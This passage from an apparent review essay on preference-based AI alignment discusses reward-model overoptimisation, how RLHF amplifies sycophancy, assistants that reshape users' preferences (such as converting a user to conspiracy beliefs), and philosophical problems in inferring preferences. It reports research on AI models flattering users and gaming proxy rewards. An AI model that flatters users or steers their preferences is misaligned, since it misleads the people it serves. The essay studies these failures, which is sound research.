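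With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = a / 2b. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data generally produced better gold scores. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, since they would only slow the gains, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have had a different distribution or that some other effect was at work.

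Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments of which replies were better as the gold standard and found that nearly the same formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation extra preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score reached with any number of replies.

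This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks, compared with about half for a straight line. It also fitted well, though slightly less so, when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. Their theoretical model gives a ceiling on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

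Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is how far the policy may move from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given reply suits a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is not the limiting factor, 600 comparisons give a ceiling of 3.8σ and 300,000 give 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about 37%. A developer who wants to optimise harder without over-optimising should therefore let K grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the data.

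All these experiments used a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. A preferentist could also accept every result. When the gold score falls, the system is failing to give the simulated people what they prefer, so the chair has as much reason to complain as anyone, and he can ask for more data or less optimisation.

The remedy is less obvious for the hedonist. If preferences relate to pleasure roughly as a proxy relates to the gold model, more comparisons will teach the system more about what people choose, including what they choose for reasons other than pleasure, so even a perfect model of preferences would still lead the system to the feed.

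### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, is evidence that what people prefer can differ from what is accurate or good for them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how optimisation can turn a moderate bias in people's choices into a much stronger one in the model. The main condition is that replies agreeing with the user are over-represented among those with high rewards. Under weak optimisation, the bias grows if agreeing with a user's mistake earns a higher average reward than correcting it.

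Suppose a starting model agrees with users' mistakes in one reply in five, and labellers choose an agreeing reply over a correction three times in four. The agreeing reply's reward is then higher by ln 3. Under the exact solution from direct preference optimisation, where β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model, the trained model agrees with the mistake 43% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it agrees more than 99.9% of the time, although a quarter of the labellers' choices favoured the correction.

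Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more likely on those prompts and correction more likely on the others.

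So optimisation strengthens honesty, rather than flattery, where people's choices reward honesty. Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of the preferences themselves rather than a failure to model them. They derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. But the penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so a developer who uses it is correcting preferences by a standard of truth.

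Such a standard is harder to find for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong and been told by other users that they were. The models said the writers were not at fault in 51% of cases.

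The preprint also describes an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model over eight rounds. Compared with people given a non-sycophantic model, those given a sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a second experiment, 804 people read a reply to an imaginary dilemma, and the effects were larger, at 62% for feeling in the right and 28% for willingness to repair the relationship.

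A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would presumably learn to flatter. The list theorist has clear grounds to object, because people came away with a worse understanding of the conflict and were less inclined to mend a friendship. The hedonist would need to know whether the comfort outweighed any later unhappiness from an unresolved quarrel, but the experiments measured only intentions straight after the conversation. The chair can say that people probably also prefer to keep their friends, but then he has to explain why that preference should override the one they expressed in their ratings.

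Longer conversations add to the pressure to agree with the user. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that when a user dislikes a model's answer, giving in is usually the best way to relieve their displeasure. A reward model trained on ratings of single replies will therefore tend to reward giving in, even if the user offered no new reason. Developers also have a commercial motive not to fix this, since people come back to the model that agrees with them.

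### Systems that change what people prefer

An AI system can satisfy more preferences by giving people what they want or by changing what they want to something it can easily provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the second possibility mathematically, letting a person's way of evaluating outcomes change over time, partly in response to what the system does. A developer then has to specify whether the person's earlier or later way of evaluating outcomes counts at each moment.

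One of their examples is Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to. His first exposure to them scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at +100. The running total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

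Satisfying the preferences Bob has now protects him only if he is not yet a believer. If he already is one when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to remove any doubts he develops. Following a person's initial preferences can also conflict with what they come to want. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and when he becomes a poet and hates it, the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows the preferences he started with.

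People often learn from experience, which is a reason to satisfy their later preferences. But a system with that objective has an incentive to influence those preferences. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant might find that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than nagging her about vegetables. Alice would then end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF for language models can resemble the objective of satisfying later preferences, because labellers judge replies after reading them, when the replies may already have persuaded or flattered them.

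A developer also cannot settle the matter from the scores alone. The scores in Bob's case could equally describe a boy who hates the piano until lessons give him a taste for it, and most people would think the lessons did him good. The list theorist can distinguish the cases because music is on her list and false beliefs are not. The hedonist can ask which version of Bob, or of the boy, is happier. The chair needs a way to choose between two sets of preferences, each of which comes out better when judged by its own standard. Similar questions arise when people come to want less because of hardship rather than an AI system.

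Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. A system could follow the preferences a person would have developed without it, but it would not help anyone improve those preferences, and might still influence people in order to satisfy them. It could optimise only one step ahead, but clickbait can be rewarded within a single step. A developer could also treat one set of preferences as correct, but would need to know which one. Every objective they examined either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences to follow.

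Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should aim to govern how AI systems influence preferences. On their account, preferences range from passing urges to lifelong values, and people form them partly by using tools and making choices. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well grounded in evidence, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This aim is no more neutral than the targets it would replace, though it seems sensible. A hedonist might accept an incoherent set of preferences that made someone happy, and some religious believers would rank obedience above reflection.

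### Keeping to where the theories agree

A defender of preferences can accept all this and reply that nobody has to build an unlimited optimiser. A system might stay among the ordinary options, where the theories agree, if it was uncertain about what people prefer, optimised mildly or did only a limited range of tasks.

Uncertainty helps least with the disagreement about value. One of Russell's machines would ask the novelist before giving him the feed. He would say yes, since he is strongly disposed to choose it, and the machine would then have no reason to withhold it. A machine that was uncertain about value would do better. If it gave the three columns of the table equal weight, the workshop would average 50, the simulation 43 and the feed 37. But if the simulation's pleasure were 200 instead of 95, its average would rise to 78 and the machine would choose it. Judging each evening by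 its lowest score would favour the workshop however intense the simulated pleasure became. Either way, the machine needs scores for pleasure and for the goods on the list, which it cannot simply infer from people's choices.

Mild optimisation has better support. In the gold-model experiments, optimisation improved the results at first and harmed them later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about very capable agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They assume, roughly, that most outcomes such an agent might seek would be far worse than the present. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An agent that acts at random on an electricity grid's software is fairly harmless, because it could hardly get a change accepted.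 Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

The committee would disagree about how much to optimise. Suppose Gao and colleagues' formula describes how much members gain from an assistant that increasingly tells them what they like to hear, and a is 1 for everyone. The list theorist thinks flattery does harm quickly, so her b is 0.25, while the hedonist's is 0.1. The list theorist's gain peaks at d = 2, where she counts a gain of 1 and the hedonist counts 1.6. The hedonist's gain peaks at d = 5, where she counts 2.5 and the list theorist counts a loss of 1.25. Both want some optimisation, but between 2 and 5 every further step makes things better by the hedonist's count and worse by the list theorist's. Having the system pick at random from all the options that are good enough does not avoid the problem if the standard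 is very high, because Kwa and colleagues' threshold result still applies.

Limiting the system's scope is the most promising of the three. Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective lets a system act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold. The committee could apply the same rule to its theories. If the novelist would otherwise watch the dull film, the rule permits the walk, the dinner and the workshop, because they score higher than the film in all three columns. It forbids the feed and the simulation.

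This rule would give the committee most of the neutrality it could want for checking spelling, booking trains and finding agents' addresses. It is much less useful for the novelist's letter, because the assistant has to start with either the praise or the flaw, and the committee may not agree that either is an improvement on the other. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. The rule also has to cover the assistant's behaviour over years as well as individual replies. If each reply is only slightly more flattering than the last, each could pass as an ordinary option while the novelist gradually loses his taste for criticism.

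## From recorded choices to preferences worth satisfying

Even a cautious assistant has to know what people prefer, but developers have only a record of what people clicked. To get from a click to a preference that the committee would want an assistant to satisfy, a developer has to decide what kind of attitude the click expresses, infer what the person wants, and correct for ignorance, hardship and spite. Each step requires a value judgement, though some of these judgements are almost uncontroversial.

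### What a click records

Suppose a contractor, Dana, is comparing two replies to the novelist, one that opens with praise and one that opens with the flaw. Her ranking could depend on which of her attitudes she consults.

| Kind of attitude | Dana's ranking |
|---|---|
| Choice disposition | When she is tired she clicks the reply on the left, which today is the praise |
| Liking | She enjoyed reading the praise more |
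| Preference about her own welfare | If the chapter were hers, she would want to hear about the flaw first |
| Judgement by a stated standard | The guidelines reward useful information, so the flaw wins |
| Judgement with everything considered | He sounds fragile tonight, so she thinks the assistant should open with praise |

The form records only a choice, and the attitude that choice expresses depends largely on the question asked. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.

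Presumably few of these people wanted a more harmful assistant. They were reporting which reply was worse by the standard in the question, so anyone who trains a harmless assistant on their choices has to reverse them first. The helpfulness labels are also judgements by a standard, but are easier to mistake for preferences because people usually like helpful replies. A driving examiner who passes a candidate likewise reports that he met the standard, whether or not she wants him to drive.

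The developer often sets the standard. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about borderline cases in a chat room, and chose labellers partly because their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. They also told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges even when a question has a clear answer. If so, some of the hedging reflects the instructions rather than the labellers' own preferences.

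So the first value judgement is the choice of standard. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used only helpfulness labels to train its starting models, and trained others on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels for comparison. The developer decides which of these assistants to build, and that decision cannot be derived from the labels. The chair liked preferences because using them avoids naming a disputed good, but "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" are thick evaluative concepts, and a target learned from these labels depends on them.

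The chair could reply that a vague standard leaves people free to express their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, apart from telling them that lying isn't. But the crowdworkers and the researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies that contained dead links. Labellers may also interpret a vague standard differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking people the same question twice will not reveal this, because each person may apply her own meaning consistently.

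### Clicks with little behind them

Some clicks may express no settled attitude. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave answers that were close to random. They apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. In other cases, people form a view when somebody asks, using whatever they notice at the time. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

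Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in PRISM, whose participants asked models their own questions and scored the replies out of 100. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person, and in 20% of the pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no preference behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as errors such as careless reading, and only 1 as a real preference that had not yet settled.

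These proportions come from 44 cases in which people had contradicted themselves, so they do not describe preference data in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Their classification depends partly on their own judgement that a routine greeting gives nobody a plausible reason to have a preference. This seems right for most people, but a lonely user might care a lot about how an assistant says hello.

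PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, shows how much wording matters. It contains two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 for harm and the second 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn partly what people think is dangerous and partly how they react to technical phrasing.

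### What people ask for and what the data contain

When people can answer in their own words, they ask for things that a choice between two replies cannot record. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM participants in 75 countries. The survey asked each person to write two to five sentences telling an AI how it should always behave. One researcher coded every answer against a list of values, a second independently coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded all the answers for comparison.

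Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. Fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other value, including a friendly or supportive manner (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from danger (21%). About 18% objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence people's opinions. Of the 229 people who mentioned human likeness, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. People also disagreed about guardrails, which some saw as protection and others as censorship.

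The 49% figure overstates the agreement about truth. Some people wanted expert consensus, others wanted every side so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular or politically incorrect views. Many answers also came with conditions. For example, one person wanted the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". If Dana picks the less human-sounding of two replies, the choice gives a reward model no information about whether she has a condition like this in mind.

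The exact percentages are uncertain because agreement between the two human coders was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and people may have left out things they took for granted. The answers also don't show which theory of value people hold, because the question was about how an AI should behave. Nobody asked for meaning in life and only 5% asked for pleasure or humour, but someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might still ask an AI for accurate train times.

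People do not always click on what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the person chose the reply with the most mistakes. That is too few to measure anything, but it shows why a developer may have to choose between what a person asked for and what she clicked on. If she asked for the truth and then picked a falsehood, she probably didn't notice it. Following her request is a value judgement, but most theories of value would support it.

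Researchers can also label preference data directly to find out which values it contains. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built a list of seven values from articles in philosophy and related journals, then assigned one to each of 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset. Seeking information accounted for 37% and knowledge for 31%, compared with 6% for wellbeing and peace and 3% for justice and rights. The audit covered rejected replies as well as chosen ones, so it mainly measured what the conversations were about, and the high share for knowledge gives the list theorist little support. If two replies both give information and the person picks the kinder one, both could be labelled "information", and the labels would not show why the person chose that reply.

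Comparing the two replies in each pair is more informative. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models and searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one reply was clearly more in line with a given value. They needed 4,000 pairs per value, with no pair used twice, and found enough for 49 values. The other 17 may not be entirely absent, but a developer who relied on these datasets would have much less evidence about them. Which conversations developers collect therefore affects which values a system can learn about, even if every label is sincere.

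### One habit and four explanations

Even if the developer knows what the question was and that people answered it carefully, she still has to infer what they want from what they do, and people often act against their own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function assigns a number to each action according to how much the person values it. A planner, which includes all the person's biases and weaknesses, turns those values into behaviour.

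Each evening, the novelist has an hour after dinner when he can either revise his chapter or ask the assistant to praise it, and he always asks for praise. All the rows of this table explain the habit equally well.

| Explanation | Value of praise | Value of revising | How he chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Praise him |
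| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option | Stop praising him |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Asks for praise whatever it is worth | Nothing in particular |
| Impatient | 1 | 3, a month later | Takes the better option, but counts later benefits at a quarter | Help him revise |

The impatient novelist discounts the value of revising to 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. This is less than the value of praise, which is 1, so he asks for praise. The indifferent novelist is like Quinn's radio man, but with a different habit.

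Watching him for longer does not settle which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits his behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. They also cite a related result: without assumptions about his rationality, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

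Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest one, the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can generate it, so a program for the explanation, plus a line or two, is also a program for the behaviour. The shortest explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
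2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations can each be written down from the behaviour in a few extra lines. For the rational one, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, then has him pick the highest reward.
3. So these three are all about as short as an explanation can be.
4. A realistic explanation has to include his particular biases. It has to specify why he counts later benefits at a quarter and not a third, and why he is impatient about revising but not about the dentist. This probably makes it longer.
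5. A preference for short programs therefore favours the three crude explanations over the realistic one.

They prove the third step for any reasonable programming language, but the fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that human biases are intricate and variable. The problem of opposite values does not depend on this conjecture, because negating both the reward and the planner in a realistic explanation produces another that fits the behaviour just as well and is hardly any longer.

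Reward models avoid this problem by assuming a planner. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people are more likely to choose the reply they value more. A model that reversed every score and assumed that people tend to choose the reply they value less would give exactly the same probabilities. In the harmfulness labels, people did choose the worse reply on purpose. The developer knows to reverse those labels because it wrote the question, not from any pattern in the choices.

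### Whether assumptions about rationality are value judgements

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result with David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

One objection is that the novelist's impatience is a fact about his psychology. A researcher could ask him, and he might say that he wishes he revised more. Brain scans might one day show that one process responds to the thought of praise and another to the thought of a finished book. Such evidence would help a great deal, and the result does not rule out using it, because the result concerns inference from behaviour alone. But his answer would be more behaviour, which the researcher has to assume is sincere. And if the scans showed two competing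 processes, somebody would still have to decide which was his real preference and which was interfering with it.

People do not fully agree about what is rational. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of decision theory. Armstrong and Mindermann report that participants in the study disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People from different cultures can also explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

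Even so, an assumption can be normative without favouring one theory of value. Nobody on the committee thinks the novelist is trying to make his life worse, so all four can reject the anti-rational explanation without making the target any less neutral.

The other assumptions are harder for rival theories of value to share. Wright's patient, who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, could be making a mistake or acting on something she values. An objective list theorist might call her fear a bias that keeps her from being healthy. A hedonist would agree only if the fear were out of proportion to the pain. If someone spends ten miserable years on a masterpiece, the hedonist will suspect a mistake, while the list theorist may see an informed choice. A developer who writes "people underweight the future" into a planner has to decide how much weight is correct, and her theory of value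 may affect the answer.

### Informed and idealised preferences

Even if the developer has inferred what people want, some of what they want is a mistake from their own point of view. Iason Gabriel sets out a series of possible targets for an AI system that deals with this step by step: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences (those that show in what she does), her informed preferences, her interests and, finally, values.

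The novelist's revealed preference is to send the letter tonight. His informed preference, the one he would have if he knew about the flaw, is probably to wait. All four members of the committee would want him to know, although the hedonist might change her mind if the news would make him miserable and he could do nothing about it.

A developer could go further and target idealised preferences, the ones a person would have after a much more demanding process. Richard Brandt described one such process, cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, until their desires stop changing. Brandt regarded this as value-free because nobody praises, pressures or rewards the person. He called any desire that survives the process rational, whatever its object.

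The process becomes difficult when someone has to compare whole lives. The philosopher David Sobel considers a traditional Amish life whose character depends partly on not knowing the alternatives. Anyone who has experienced a dozen other ways of living can no longer find out what such a life is like from the inside. The order of experiences also matters, and no single order is obviously correct. A quiet village may seem peaceful after ten years in a city but dull before them.

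The idealised novelist may also be too different from the actual one to speak for him. Someone who has vividly imagined life as a surgeon, a monk and a prime minister might find debut novels trivial and advise the actual novelist to give up writing. A desire satisfactionist can answer that the idealised self should say what he would want for his actual self, given that self's tastes and talents. This test is better, but it relies on more than the facts because it assumes that the idealised self cares about the actual one.

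### Preferences shaped by hardship

Information does not help much when people have learned not to want what they cannot get. Amartya Sen describes people who have been poor and powerless for so long that they take pleasure in small mercies and train themselves to desire no more than they can expect. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was ill or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty, although widows were among the most deprived people there. A developer who relied on the widows' answers would conclude that they needed very little.

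Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Two of Martha Nussbaum's examples from India show that better information changes some of them, while others persist in people who already know the facts. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with. They then began to demand better. Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, knew that men earned more for lighter work and could win promotion, but she did not protest because she saw this as the way things were.

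Suppose the writers' association has a member whose family never let her study. She asks the assistant to help her type her brother's manuscripts and says she wants nothing else. The chair would want the assistant to mention the evening courses and then respect her answer. The list theorist would worry that her answer reflects what her family allowed rather than what would be good for her. The hedonist would ask whether she is happy. Depending on his religion, the believer might admire her devotion or think her family had wronged her.

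Nussbaum's solution is a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with others. She offers the list as a basis for politics and leaves people free not to use these capabilities. She still identifies suspect preferences by their content, much as an objective list theorist would.

Correcting preferences too readily is risky. Uma Narayan argues that women who comply with restrictive customs are often making a bargain. They may dislike veiling, for example, but accept it for the standing it brings in their community, because that is the best trade available. Treating their choices as symptoms would ignore what they understand about their own situation. An assistant that kept urging the member to take courses could cause a quarrel at home that she had sensibly decided to avoid.

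### Spite, and preferences about other people's lives

Other corrections protect people from someone else's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that advocates of preference-based alignment themselves count antisocial preferences among its challenges. Harsanyi's answer was to exclude malicious preferences, but the committee's hedonist might not accept it. Jeremy Bentham held that even the pleasure of ill will is good in itself while it lasts, and is bad only because of the harm it leads to. A hedonist of this kind would count both the spiteful member's pleasure and the victim's pain, which will usually be greater.

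Applying the exclusion means judging motives. Suppose a member asks for help with a savage review of a rival's new book. He may be spiteful or he may think the book is bad, and he may not know which. If the assistant refuses whenever it suspects envy, it will probably also turn away many honest critics.

Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion, which covers external preferences. These are preferences about what other people get or how they live, whereas personal preferences are about what someone will do or enjoy herself. If a city had to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, some residents who never swim might prefer the pool because they admire athletes or think theatre is immoral. Dworkin argues that counting these preferences gives the swimmers extra weight just because others favour them. It can also make a person's share depend on whether others think his way of life is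 worthy, which Dworkin thinks is incompatible with treating people as equals.

The association faces the same kind of problem. Suppose 40 of its 300 members want the assistant's help with erotic fiction, 60 want it to refuse such requests from anyone, and the other 200 have no view. The result is 40 to 0 in favour of helping if the committee counts only personal preferences, but 60 to 40 against if it also counts external preferences.

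H. L. A. Hart replied that counting external preferences does not count anyone twice. He argued that each person still has one vote, and that the real inequality would be ignoring someone's vote because it concerns others. The believer on the committee would probably agree, since the preference he cares about most, that the assistant never lie for anyone, is external. Dworkin could answer that a concern about lying belongs in an argument about what is right, not in a count of what people want. That is reasonable, but it comes from a liberal theory of equality that not everyone shares.

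Dworkin's filter, which removes external preferences, would leave very little of what paid labellers produce. Dana was judging a reply to someone else's request, so if her click expressed a preference at all, it was probably an external one. A developer would have to treat such labels as judgements of quality and look elsewhere for personal preferences, most likely in the choices users make for themselves, which are more easily swayed by flattery.

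### The correction dilemma

Preferentists therefore face a dilemma. If an AI system satisfies people's preferences uncorrected, its target is compatible with few theories of value, because it includes preferences that come from mistakes, resignation and spite. Even most desire satisfactionists would object, since they count only informed desires. If a developer corrects the preferences first, the corrections reflect some view about what is good or right, and people who reject that view have a reason to reject the target.

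| Correction | Who has most reason to want it | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Supply missing facts | All four committee members | The hedonist, when the truth hurts and changes nothing |
| Discount what hardship taught people to want | The list theorist | The chair, if the person stands by her preference, or a believer who values contentment |
| Exclude malice | The believer, and Kantians | A hedonist who agrees with Bentham |
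| Exclude preferences about other people's lives | Liberals who argue from rights | The believer, whose conscience concerns how others act |

A preferentist could reply that the corrections need not refer to anything good. On this view, a developer should correct only the procedure by which people form preferences, for example by giving them facts and time or by checking that they answer the same question the same way twice. Whatever they prefer afterwards is worth satisfying, even if it is counting blades of grass. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences both take this approach. Elster starts from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. For Elster, the fox's preference is defective because it came about through a process that the fox neither noticed nor chose.

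Nussbaum objects that we cannot tell whether a preference is bad from how it formed. A short person who dreamed as a child of becoming a great basketball player may gradually stop wanting it without ever deciding to. Most people would see this as a normal part of growing up. Jayamma could stop wanting fair pay in much the same way, but people would judge her case differently because they think everyone is owed fair pay but not a basketball career. Elster can answer that the would-be basketball player would probably endorse the change on reflection, but Jayamma might endorse hers as well.

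Procedures that seem neutral can also favour one side. For example, a developer might drop labellers who contradict themselves. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, out of 100, than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Either way, the filter would produce a stricter standard of harm, and people who think AI systems refuse too much would have grounds to object. Whether it would also produce a better reward model is an open question.

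Somebody also has to design the procedure. The facts that bear on the novelist's letter include the flaw, the agents' response times, the number of famous books that agents turned down and the chance that he will lose heart if he waits. His decision could depend on which of these he hears last. An idealised process would presumably give him all of them in a balanced way, but what counts as balanced depends on how much each fact matters. The designer must also decide when the reflection should end. A night's sleep might be enough for a letter, but a decision to leave a religious community could take years of reflection, and some believers would regard that reflection as a temptation.

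Procedural corrections are still less partisan than corrections of content, particularly when the person makes them herself. The assistant can tell the novelist about the flaw rather than predict what he would want if he knew about it. If he sends the letter anyway, the assistant has not replaced his judgement with its own. The chair can accept the novelist's decision as the informed preference he was looking for. The list theorist can accept it because the novelist has learned something, and the believer because the assistant has been honest. Simple factual corrections nearly escape the dilemma, although choosing which facts to mention takes some judgement.

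The method is less useful when more information doesn't change a preference. The member who types her brother's manuscripts may hear all about the evening courses and still decline, and the reviewer may admit that he is envious and still want his savage review. The committee then has to accept the preference or overrule it, and its members' theories give them different reasons for doing either. The method is also hard to apply to training data. Dana could explain her choice if asked, and might change it if she learned that the novelist had forty agents waiting. But her employer has stored her click without her reasons, and nobody is likely to go back and ask her.

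## Whose preferences count and how they are combined

A developer who knew exactly what Dana wanted would know only one person's preferences. A target that covers many people also needs a membership rule, which fixes whose preferences count, and a combination rule, which turns conflicting preferences into a single decision. The instruction to satisfy people's preferences doesn't specify either rule. The other committee members' theories give them reasons to care which rules the chair picks, even if he regards both as administrative details.

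### Who counts

The association is planning a summer retreat and asks the assistant to order breakfast. The cheapest eggs come from caged hens. Of the 300 members, 200 want the cheaper breakfast and would each gain 1 from it, on some common scale. Another 50 object to the caging and would each lose 3, and the rest don't eat breakfast. The cheap eggs therefore produce a net gain of 200 − 150 = 50.

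Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences, so a machine that followed it would give the hens only as much weight as people's concern for them. The hedonist cannot accept this, because she thinks pain counts whoever feels it. If 400 hens would each lose 2 on the same scale, their combined loss of 800 would bring her total to 750 against.

Counting the hens through human preferences also misrepresents the members who care about them. Those members object to the cages because they think the cages are bad for the hens, not because the cages upset people. If those 50 members lost interest, their objection would vanish from the total, though nothing would have changed for the hens. If Dworkin's filter covers preferences about how animals live, it would remove the objection even while the members still cared.

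The preferences that count could include those of animals. Researchers can learn what hens prefer, for example, by watching what they choose. But including animals would not account for the view of someone who values a wild river for its own sake, because a river has no preferences. Anyone voting on the river's behalf would need a theory of value to decide how to vote.

A defender of using human preferences can say that humans will have to make these decisions anyway. An environmentalist could agree, and accept a vote among humans as a fair procedure, but still object to adding up preferences, because that treats her judgement about the river as just another want, like wanting cheap eggs.

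Nobody can ask future people what they prefer, and their preferences will depend partly on the AI systems that people build now. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrates the harm of leaving them out by imagining that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to work on AI had succeeded, and had aligned a system to the values of their day. If people had relied on that system ever since, it would have held back moral change. Freedman's remedy is to keep recruiting new people for the system to learn from and to drop earlier participants. Whether this remedy appeals depends on one's theory of value. A religious believer who thinks morals have declined since 1956 would object, and an objective list theorist would ask whether the newest preferences are any better than the old ones.

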